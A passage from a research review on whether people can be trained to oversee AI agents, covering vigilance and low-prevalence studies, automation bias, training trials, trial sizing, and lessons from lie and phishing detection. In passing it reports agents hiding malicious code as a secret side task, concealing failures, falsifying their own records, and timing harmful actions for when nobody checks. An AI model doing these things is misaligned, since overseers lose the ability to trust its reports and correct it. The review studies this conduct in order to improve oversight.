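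One suggestion was that people had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key because they were so used to answering "absent". Letting people correct their last answer eliminated the effect in some later experiments, but not with realistic X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists further replications with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

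The effect may be much larger for the rarest targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game had to look for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The evidence that people miss targets because their response criterion shifts is much clearer here than it is for long watches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not reliably change, with an estimated difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The real shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because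 smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

Some reluctance to flag actions makes sense when failures are rare. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible should flag an action only if its appearance is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for a failure as for a harmless action, where p is the base rate of failures. This threshold is 1 when half of the actions are failures and 99 when 1% are. With a d′ of 2.49, an observer who follows this rule would catch 89% of failures at the 50% base rate but only 27% at the 1% base rate, with no loss of skill. Her false alarm rate would fall from 11% to 0.1%.

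That calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion at a 1% base rate is the same as it was when half of the actions were failures. An employer who praises overseers for accuracy would therefore encourage them to miss rare failures, even if the employer most wants to prevent those failures.

Caruso and colleagues found that this reluctance grew more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In the coding-agent experiment, by contrast, most participants learned from the feedback that they had let a defect through. In a job where failures are rare, the same kind of feedback could instead make people more reluctant to report one.

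In some experiments, people who sorted ambiguous items one at a time without feedback counted more of them as examples of a category as genuine examples became rarer. An overseer who judges borderline cases of overreach, and never learns which were real, might likewise flag more of them as clear cases disappear. In visual search, however, withholding feedback has usually reduced people's reluctance to report rare targets without reversing it.

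Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A lapse in attention can look like a stricter criterion, as the calculation for the long watch showed, so their explanation may be compatible with the pooled results. But it would favour a different remedy, because telling people to flag more readily does not help when their minds are wandering.

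### People lose track of what the machine is doing

An overseer who notices that something has gone wrong may still not know enough about the situation to respond. Psychologists call that knowledge situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in a navigation task where an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules, made some of the decisions. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively doing the task to passively following it.

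Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people decided after a failure, but not their hit and false alarm rates, so the result does not show directly whether sensitivity or the criterion changes. A loss of sensitivity seems likely whenever an action is dangerous only in context. Suppose Priya's agent asks to delete last week's backup. This is harmless if the agent has already made and tested a new one, and reckless otherwise. Priya can tell which is the case only if she has followed the work. If she hasn't, becoming more suspicious would only make her refuse the request in both cases.

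A course can't teach her this in advance, because the knowledge is specific to one run. It could teach her to ask what has happened since she last looked, but she would still need a record of those events and time to read it.

### When checking less is sensible

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, but checking takes time. Suppose that a check takes one dollar's worth of the overseer's time and catches 80% of failures. The expected saving from a check is the base rate of failures times 0.80 times the cost of a missed failure. The check is worth making if that saving is more than one dollar.

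| Base rate | Cost of a missed failure | Expected saving per check | Worth a $1 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.40 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $4.00 | Yes |

When one action in 1,000 is a failure, checking pays only if a missed failure costs more than $1,250. It is therefore worth reading a change to a customer database before approving it, but not worth reading every routine command. Developers who check important code more strictly than prototypes are acting roughly in line with this calculation.

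But overseers don't know the base rate of failures. Someone who has seen 300 actions without a failure can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In the example with a $500 loss, checking is worthwhile at some rates below 1% and not at others. Silent defects make experience even less informative, because work that seemed fine may not have been. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* also suggests that busy operators may rely on earlier judgements of a machine's reliability because gathering new evidence takes effort. Those judgements could be out of date if the developer has since changed the agent or the user has given it a harder kind of task.

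The person who does the checking may also not be the person harmed by a failure, as with Anthropic's testers. For a worker in that position, approving without reading can be sensible even if it is bad for the employer.

The calculation also assumes that failures occur at the same rate whether or not anyone checks. That is reasonable for honest errors, but an agent with a hidden aim could save its harmful actions for when it expected nobody to check. A low failure rate in the past would then give little reason to check less. Random checks would be harder for such an agent to exploit than a predictable schedule.

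### The skills that automation takes away

The calculation holds the overseer's skill constant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation erodes that skill. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. But operators who only watch get little practice at the work they may have to take over. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. They also acquire that knowledge mainly by acting and seeing the result, so Bainbridge doubted that operators would retain much classroom theory without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

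Besides general skill, operators need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine has no such preparation. The machine may also have made the fault harder to see by compensating for it until the fault was beyond control.

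Bainbridge also argued that when a computer is given decisions because it makes them better than people do, its operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. She called monitoring such a system an impossible task. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work. Her paper draws on studies of industrial plants and aircraft but does not report an experiment of its own.

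Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who delegate work to agents think critically less often, lose track of the work and rely on shortcuts, which makes them worse at judging what the agents do. If developers then train agents on these people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed reports that discourage scrutiny further. The evidence for these steps varies in strength.

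| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Shown with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading what they approve | Users' accounts and company reports | Partly, though the causes are unclear |
| Experienced users rely on shortcuts | Interviews with software developers | Yes, by their own account |
| People lose track of the work | Older automation and developers' accounts | Reported, but inferred as a cause of missed failures |
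| Using agents weakens skill and judgement | Older automation, chatbots and AI-assisted writing | No, inferred |
| Agents conceal their failures | Tests of agents that could not complete a task | Yes |
| Agents learn which failures people miss | The tests of concealment | No, inferred |
| Careless approvals train agents to discourage scrutiny | Chatbots that flatter their users | No, presented as a possibility |

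The central claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, is therefore one of the least tested. The interviews that Passi helped to conduct show that developers take shortcuts, but not that they took fewer before they had agents. The essay-writing study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model, but this does not show that they would miss an agent's mistakes.

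A direct test would measure the same people's hit and false alarm rates before and after months of working with agents, and compare the results with those of people who had worked without agents. Searches found no such study, and Mitchell and colleagues call for such research. No effect of experience was detected in the coding-agent experiment, but this is only weak evidence against the claim because the experiment was small and did not follow people over time.

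The training loop has some indirect support from the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding models for human approval made their wrong answers harder to catch. But the experiment did not test whether a tired overseer's approvals make an agent harder to oversee, because the evaluators were not worn down by long use of AI and the models were not agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that users only have to evaluate a search engine's results, but have to authorise an agent's actions, often as part of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder than judging search results, but it does not show that people can't improve with practice.

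### Failures that nobody has described

Participants in the clock test knew they were looking for a double step, and those in the search experiment knew they were looking for a tool, but an agent can fail in ways that neither its user nor its developer has thought of. *How did I miss that?* gives some idea of how much it matters to know exactly what to look for. Observers searched for both specific objects and anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific objects. These observers still knew which categories to look for, whereas an overseer may not know even that much about an agent's next failure.

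Practice with one target may not help with another. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, inserted extra trials with known targets and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then missed fewer rare targets. But when there were two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. Bainbridge had similarly pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, and she recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses to particular faults.

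The displays also differ in how long they stay visible. People who looked away during the clock test could miss a signal, much as someone watching an agent live may miss actions that scroll past. A permission prompt or a finished program stays on the screen, more like an X-ray image, so the overseer can take more time. But an X-ray screener searches a picture for an object, while an overseer may have to work out what a command will do and whether the user wanted it.

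Signal detection theory does not remove this problem, because d′ measures only how well an overseer detects the kinds of failure planted in the test. It cannot be measured for failures that nobody thought to plant. An overseer could have a d′ of 3 for destructive commands and close to zero for disguised data theft, and an average of the two would depend on how many of each the experimenters had planted.

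## Trials of training people to oversee automation and AI

Searches of the research literature and the web found no controlled trial that trained people to spot misaligned behaviour in AI agents. The closest experiment, *Coding With "Enemy"*, measured how well people detect sabotage without such training. Over 100 developers each spent around five hours on a coding task with an agent built on one of four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent tried to complete a hidden side task by inserting malicious code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it.

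Feedback from the participants suggests that they reviewed little of the code, trusted the agent too much and found its cover story plausible. A course could easily tell developers to review more code and trust the agent less, but seeing through a plausible cover story is a skill that may be much harder to teach.

The evidence on training itself comes from other tasks. In most of them, the machine or AI made unintended errors, and in one, the researchers had instructed it to persuade. Some learners experienced failures of the system they were about to supervise, while others studied where a particular AI makes mistakes or took a general lesson about AI.

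### Experiencing failures instead of hearing about them

A research group in Berlin ran several experiments with a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid monitors the system, raises an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The aid can miss a fault or misdiagnose one. The operator can catch either error by checking tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appears for ten seconds when clicked. Two small side tasks compete for the operator's attention.

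Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand, then came back on another day to learn to use a diagnostic aid. The experimenters told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students and missed two for the other half. The experimenters had the second group record every fault they saw and gave them feedback, to make sure they noticed the misses.

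In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Information checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

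The students who had experienced misses checked about a third more often and were far less likely to overlook the first fault the automation missed. Judging by the percentages, each group had only nine to eleven people, so one person changes a rate by about ten points, but the gap on the first miss is still unlikely to be due to chance. The warning alone had little effect, since four in five of the students who received only the warning overlooked that fault.

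By the second missed fault, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The warned group seems to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training. The benefit of the training was therefore that people could learn this before their first real failure. That matters much more if the first failure on the job is a deleted database than if it is a wrong figure in a draft.

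Bahner and colleagues did not report how often students declared a fault when nothing was wrong, so d′ cannot be calculated. The training changed how often students checked the readings, and a student who suspected a fault could find out by checking, so greater suspicion is less of a concern here than with permission prompts.

Experiencing missed alarms did not help students reject the false diagnosis at the end. About 74% of students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had looked at only about 60% of the readings needed to verify the aid's earlier diagnoses. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had looked at 89% on average, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. So checking diagnoses carefully did protect students, but experiencing missed alarms had not taught them to do it.

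The limitation applies in the other direction too. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Trainees then verified its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they checked no more often while the aid was silent. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that earlier experiment accepted a false diagnosis. This is much lower than 74%, but the type of training can't explain the whole difference, because the 21% includes people who had only been warned.

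People evidently learned to distrust one function of the machine but kept trusting the other. If the same holds for AI agents, a course in which Priya's agent deletes files without telling her would prepare her to look for unreported deletions, but it might not prepare her for an agent that reports a deletion and gives a false reason for it.

### How long the effect lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used the same simulation to study the effect of a single failure over a longer period. All 88 participants were engineering students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand and had been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was false. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, over 30 minutes or two hours, before giving a false one.

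Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure (20%) accepted the false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). In the two-hour groups, the early failure also made students more thorough throughout the session. Those who had experienced it looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and took no longer to decide.

Their trust fell sharply after the failure and then partly recovered as the aid kept being right, but they continued the extra checking. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that exposure to failure can change people's behaviour for longer than it changes their trust. However, only 11 people made the error. The failure at the end was also of the same type as the one at the start, so the result doesn't show whether the effect transfers to other types of failure.

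Five of those 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. An employer who tracked only whether overseers opened the right files would have counted all five as careful.

In a later experiment with a similar simulation, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours and took a three-hour test a week later. The automatic system they trained with either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a misdiagnosis in the test, which matches the earlier failure of transfer. The groups differed in how much they trusted the system after training, but these differences disappeared during the test. A course that works mainly by lowering trust may therefore lose its effect once people have watched the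 real system perform well for an hour or two.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people still accepted a false diagnosis after experiencing an earlier failure. But a fall from nine errors to two would still be useful, so despite the review's wording, it is worth testing whether training reduces the problem.

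### Learning where a particular AI fails

Onboarding teaches people the strengths and weaknesses of a specific system before they use it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes basing onboarding on rules written in ordinary language. For example, one rule might be that an invoice-processing agent often confuses American and European dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy for automation bias.

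A good rule could help much more than a general warning, because it directs limited attention to where the failures are. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices. It gets the date wrong on 20% of the 100 invoices with ambiguous dates and on 1% of the other 900, making 29 errors in total. An overseer with time to check 100 invoices would find about three errors by choosing at random, but 20 by checking the ambiguous dates. She would not need to be better at recognising wrong dates or more suspicious of the agent in general.

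With this method, she still misses the nine other errors in the example. If the developer updates the agent so that it handles dates correctly but makes mistakes with currencies, she will check the wrong invoices. The rule might even be harmful if the agent has a hidden aim, since the agent could put its manipulations where it expects nobody to look.

Showing people a sample of the AI's successes and failures, and letting them draw their own conclusions, takes less work than writing rules. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such a sample by showing 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five errors, in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

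Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the auction's rules, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth. Someone who expected it to succeed 90% of the time, and cared only about the money, should have bid 45 cents.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Bid that matches the observed success rate | Average bid |
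|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People who saw more errors used the tool less, as they should. But their average bid fell by only six cents from the top row to the bottom, while the matching bid fell by 20. People may have bid so little after seeing nine successes because they doubted their own ability to describe a diagram. Those doubts may also partly explain why their bids changed so little. The comparison still suggests that people adjust too weakly to the failures they see.

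Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off the tool more, because such errors are more surprising. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and nobody had to recognise a faulty diagram, so it does not show whether seeing errors improves detection. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments should vary how easy the pattern of errors is to learn, which designers of an onboarding course would also need to know.

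### General lessons about AI

AI literacy courses teach how AI systems work and where they tend to fail, but don't prepare people for a particular system. They appeal to employers because one course covers every tool. They are also much easier to evaluate badly, because a learner can finish one knowing more about AI, or just feeling more knowledgeable, without getting better at catching its mistakes.

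*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a lesson in which people play the part of a language model going through its own training. The lesson clearly raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, which averaged 55.2 among the 141 who took it and 51.4 among the 133 in the comparison group. Ratings of trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 points with the lesson and 0.37 without it, possibly because the comparison group's material also discussed the limitations of AI. Neither rating measures whether people would notice a wrong answer.

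*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) came closer to measuring detection. Some pupils at one school attended a workshop on using language models for science problems, and a test two days later included prompts that left out information needed to solve the problem. The workshop improved how pupils managed their use of the AI. But the school's timetable determined who attended, so the two groups may already have differed in scientific ability. Noticing a gap in a prompt is also a different skill from noticing a fault in an answer. The study did not test whether the benefit lasted longer than two days or transferred to new tasks.

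In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their views on political topics. Some participants first saw a brief warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views moved 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

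The researchers gave the model an aim to pursue, so the experiment is more relevant to misaligned behaviour than studies of AI mistakes are. But participants did not have to say whether the model was manipulating them. They also never talked to a model that gave a balanced account, so they may have become equally resistant to good arguments. Their trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did more than make them distrust AI as a whole. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, by contrast, a briefing on manipulation made no significant difference.

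Trust ratings are a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from overreliance, a behaviour such as accepting a wrong output. People may rely on a system they distrust because it saves time or effort.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the experts were significantly more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand if they believed it came from an AI. These experts already said they distrusted AI, so a course that made them more distrustful would have strengthened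 an attitude that had not stopped them from accepting its mistakes.

Teaching people a procedure for checking answers is more practical, but it can also fail. *Confirmation Bias* reports two experiments with simple procedures for evaluating a language model's answers, and neither procedure had an overall advantage. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalyses earlier work that had seemed to favour a simple procedure. Evaluators in that work probably did well by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This raises scores while the model is usually right, but it provides no check on the model when evaluators don't know the answer, which is when they most need one.

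### Knowing the subject

If people defer when they don't know the answer, teaching them the subject might help more than teaching them about AI. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants. Both groups first took a short lesson on effective praise, which is specific and recognises effort, unlike a simple "good job". They then judged whether tutors had praised students effectively in 20 responses under each of several conditions. In one condition, they saw only the AI's verdict, which was wrong for four of the 20.

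The tutors followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the lay participants did (66.0% against 75.5%), but they also got fewer judgements right overall (70.3% against 74.2%), though that second difference could be chance. The published averages imply that the tutors also overruled the AI more often when it was right, which explains how both results can hold.

| AI's verdict shown without an explanation | Tutors | Lay participants |
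|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected (hit rate) | 34% | 25% |
| Right verdicts rejected (false alarm rate) | 21% | 13% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The groups were equally poor at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, but the tutors were more willing to overrule it. If a study had reported only how often people followed wrong advice, the tutors would have appeared better at spotting the AI's errors.

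This is a weak test of subject knowledge, however, because the tutors had no measurable advantage in the subject. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the lay participants. The AI's four wrong verdicts were also on difficult cases, since both groups got more than half of such cases wrong without advice. The results show that a tutor's training does not automatically make someone better at overseeing an AI that judges tutoring, but not what effect real expertise would have.

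Physicians have that expertise, but a model's wrong answers can sway them too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When they disagreed with the model and its advice had no supporting citation, they resisted 92% of its wrong answers but adopted only 34% of its right ones. When they judged that a citation supported the advice, they resisted 35% of the wrong answers and adopted 77% of the right ones.

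The physicians were worse at telling good advice from bad when it came with a supporting citation (d′ was 0.35, compared with about 1.0 without one), and they were also readier to accept it. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been harder to recognise even without them. Still, the physicians knew the subject and looked at the sources, and they accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong answers that seemed to have support. An agent that meant to mislead them could choose citations that seemed to support its wrong answers.

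People may therefore need training in both the subject and oversight. A physician needs medical knowledge to recognise that a treatment is wrong, and might also need practice in asking what a citation leaves out. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by giving some people a lesson in the subject, some a lesson in checking the AI, some both and some neither. We found no such experiment on AI agents.

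### What a fair trial would need

Anthropic's test of permission prompts provides a starting point, because it hid one seeded failure among ordinary prompts and people did not know what to expect. Its testers had a hit rate of about 14%. Suppose that a course doubled this to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with the usual two-sided 5% test, a trial that showed each person one seeded failure would need about 130 people in each group. The number comes from a standard formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates without and with training:

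n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Smaller improvements require far more people.

| Hit rate without training | Hit rate with training | People needed per group (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 40% | 40 |
| 14% | 28% | 130 |
| 14% | 20% | 610 |
| 6% | 12% | 350 |

A trial with 23 students, the number Bahner and colleagues analysed, could detect only a very large effect. Showing each person several failures would reduce the number of participants needed, but it could also teach the untrained group. In the Berlin results, students who had only received a warning at first overlooked 80% of the faults the automation missed, but only 22% after experiencing a single failure. If untrained people learn that much from the first seeded failure, only that failure gives a clean comparison between them and people who took the course.

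The trial also has to count refusals of harmless actions. Suppose that before training people have a hit rate of 14% and wrongly refuse 0.5% of harmless commands, which gives a d′ of 1.5. If the course raised the hit rate to 28% only by making people more suspicious, the false alarm rate would rise to about 1.9%. If the hit rate rose to 28% while false alarms stayed at 0.5%, d′ would rise to about 2.0. With 130 people per group and 50 harmless prompts per person, the experimenters would expect about 122 wrong refusals in the first case and 33 in the second. They could tell these apart, as long as the analysis allowed for a few people producing most of the refusals.

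These harmless trials take almost no extra work, because the ordinary prompts in the session already provide them. But the programmers who use prompts to steer the agent pointed out that some refusals have nothing to do with danger. The experimenters should ask people afterwards why they refused a command, and whether they noticed anything wrong with one they approved.

A trial needs an untrained group, because practice alone may produce a gain like the one Dissanayake and colleagues saw after feedback. The untrained group should spend the same amount of time with the agent and take a course of similar length on something else, such as writing better instructions. Otherwise only the trained group would have reason to suspect that the experiment was about catching failures. A third group, given only a one-line instruction to refuse when in doubt, would show whether the course achieves more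 than that.

To test whether the training transfers to new kinds of failure, half of each group should face a kind that the course covered, such as a destructive command, and the other half should face one that it did not, such as disguised data theft. Each kind needs several examples, because a single one might be unusually easy or hard to detect, as some of the silent defects in the coding-agent experiment were.

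Finally, half the people should take the test soon after the course and the other half some weeks later. No one should take it twice, for the same reason that each person should see only one failure. Two groups, two kinds of failure and two test dates make eight combinations, so with 130 people in each, the trial would need 1,040 people. This is almost exactly the number of testers that Anthropic recruited, so a trial of this size is feasible for a large company. Adding the group with the one-line instruction would bring the total to 1,560, and the experimenters would have to recruit extra people for the later test to allow for dropouts. Showing that the gain was smaller for new failures than for familiar ones would require even larger groups.

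Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise much of the research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A trial of permission prompts would partly avoid these problems if people worked on their own projects, with the dangerous command displayed but never run, as in Anthropic's test. It would still cover only failures that are visible in a single command.

Testing whether people can learn to catch an agent that conceals its aim would be much more expensive. If untrained developers catch 6% of sabotage in a five-hour task, as in *Coding With "Enemy"*, a trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a rise to 12%. Comparing two groups would therefore take 3,500 hours of paid programming, and testing for transfer or bringing participants back for a second visit would add more. A shorter task would be cheaper, but it would give the agent less time to earn the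 developer's trust and less code in which to hide the sabotage.

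## Training to detect lies, phishing and hidden threats

Few people have tried to train overseers to detect an agent that hides its aim, but researchers and employers have spent decades training people to detect human deception. Psychologists have taught people to spot liars, companies have taught staff to recognise phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password), and airports have taught X-ray screeners to find weapons in bags. In all three fields somebody hides the threat on purpose, which makes them more similar to misaligned behaviour than the experiments on faulty automation are. Training has helped a little with lies and very little with phishing. It seems to help more with baggage screening, though that evidence is less well controlled.

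### Detecting lies without training

Most people are poor at telling when a stranger is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Counting each "lie" judgement as a flag gives a hit rate of 0.47 and a false alarm rate of 0.39, so d′ is only about 0.2 and the criterion is about 0.2, a slight bias towards judging statements true.

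These judges saw or heard a stranger briefly and had no way to check the facts. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges had received training or already knew the speaker. Judges were better at detecting lies when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them, and speakers who were motivated to be believed tended to look deceptive.

The signs of lying are also faint. Researchers have examined 158 possible cues in people's behaviour. Most had no link with lying, and the rest had only a weak one. For example, liars move their hands slightly less and take slightly longer to answer.

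### What lie-detection training achieved

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, by Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), combined 30 studies, with 3,614 participants, that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Bond and DePaulo found that untrained judges were right 54% of the time, four points better than guessing, and estimated that lead at about 0.4 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is roughly ten percentage points. By that rough conversion, training would raise accuracy from 54% to about 57%.

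Only 11 of the studies reported lies and truths separately. In those, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but made no reliable difference to the recognition of truths (0.06). Catching more lies without doubting more honest speakers would mean that people had become better at telling lies from truths. However, the results for truths varied widely. Six studies found a significant improvement, while three found that trained people doubted significantly more honest speakers.

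The content of the course mattered more than whether people had one.

| What the course taught or provided | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each judgement was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Body language and tone of voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| The content of what people say | 7 | 0.65 |

Courses on content taught people to look for features that are more common in true accounts, such as plentiful detail, spontaneous corrections and admissions of having forgotten something. Feedback alone had a small effect, which disappeared when Hauch and colleagues removed one unusual study. They suggest that trainees learned they had been wrong but not which sign they should have used. Some courses on body language taught people to treat a behaviour as a sign of lying when it is actually less common in liars.

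The advantage of content courses is hard to separate from a change in how readily people call a statement true. Five of the seven content courses taught signs of truth, while the other kinds of course taught signs of lying. Courses about truth improved the recognition of truths by 0.78 standard deviations, and courses about lying did not improve it. In one experiment that Hauch and colleagues describe, people who learned cues unrelated to honesty still called more statements true or more statements false, depending on whether the cues were presented as signs of truth or of lying. Such a shift could explain much of the difference between the results for lies and for truths. It can't explain the rise in overall accuracy, because when half the statements are lies, people lose about as much accuracy on one kind of statement as they gain on the other.

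Published studies found an effect almost twice as large as unpublished ones did (0.37 against 0.20), which suggests that the literature overstates the benefit of training. Only courses longer than 20 minutes had an effect. About 86% of the studies tested students. Hauch and colleagues call for follow-up tests to find out whether the benefit lasts.

Micro-expressions are fleeting facial movements that supposedly betray a hidden emotion, and commercial training in recognising them is popular. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this training, a sham course or no training, then showed each person five videos of people lying or telling the truth. The trained group was no better than the others at telling lies from truth.

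### Which of these cues an AI could show

Cues from demeanour depend on a human body under strain. A frightened liar's voice may rise or their hand movements may change, but an AI agent's written report contains no such cues.

The content cues worked best with people, but they probably don't carry over to AI agents either. Someone who describes a real event draws on memory, which supplies incidental details and leaves gaps. A language model can add details, a correction or an admission of doubt to a false report as easily as to a true one. An overseer who learned to trust detailed accounts might therefore become easier to mislead.

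People can check a statement against evidence without relying on how the speaker behaves. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who knew about the speakers' incentives to lie could tell lies from truths almost perfectly, even though the speakers' behaviour had not revealed who was lying. Real cases would be much harder because the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, but the result shows that outside information can contribute much more than demeanour.

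An overseer rarely knows an agent's incentives so exactly, but may know where the agent would gain from faking a result. If an automatic scorer rewards an agent for passing tests, the tests are a sensible place to look for cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to fool such a scorer.

Priya can use the same approach to check her agent's claim that it deleted only old debugging files. She doesn't need to know how an AI lies to compare the claim with a list of deleted files that the operating system keeps and the agent cannot edit. Protecting the list from edits matters because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in the Hugging Face case. This check works only for actions that leave a trace, and Priya has to know which record would contradict the claim. A course could teach people which actions leave a trace and which records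 to check, but searches found no trial of such a course.

### A hospital's trial of phishing training

Phishing training resembles an overseer's task more closely than judging a stranger's face does, because it deals with text on a screen during ordinary work. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent out eight rounds of imitation phishing emails between January and October 2023, using ten different messages. In one group, staff who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw training, either a page to read or an interactive exercise,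 which gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

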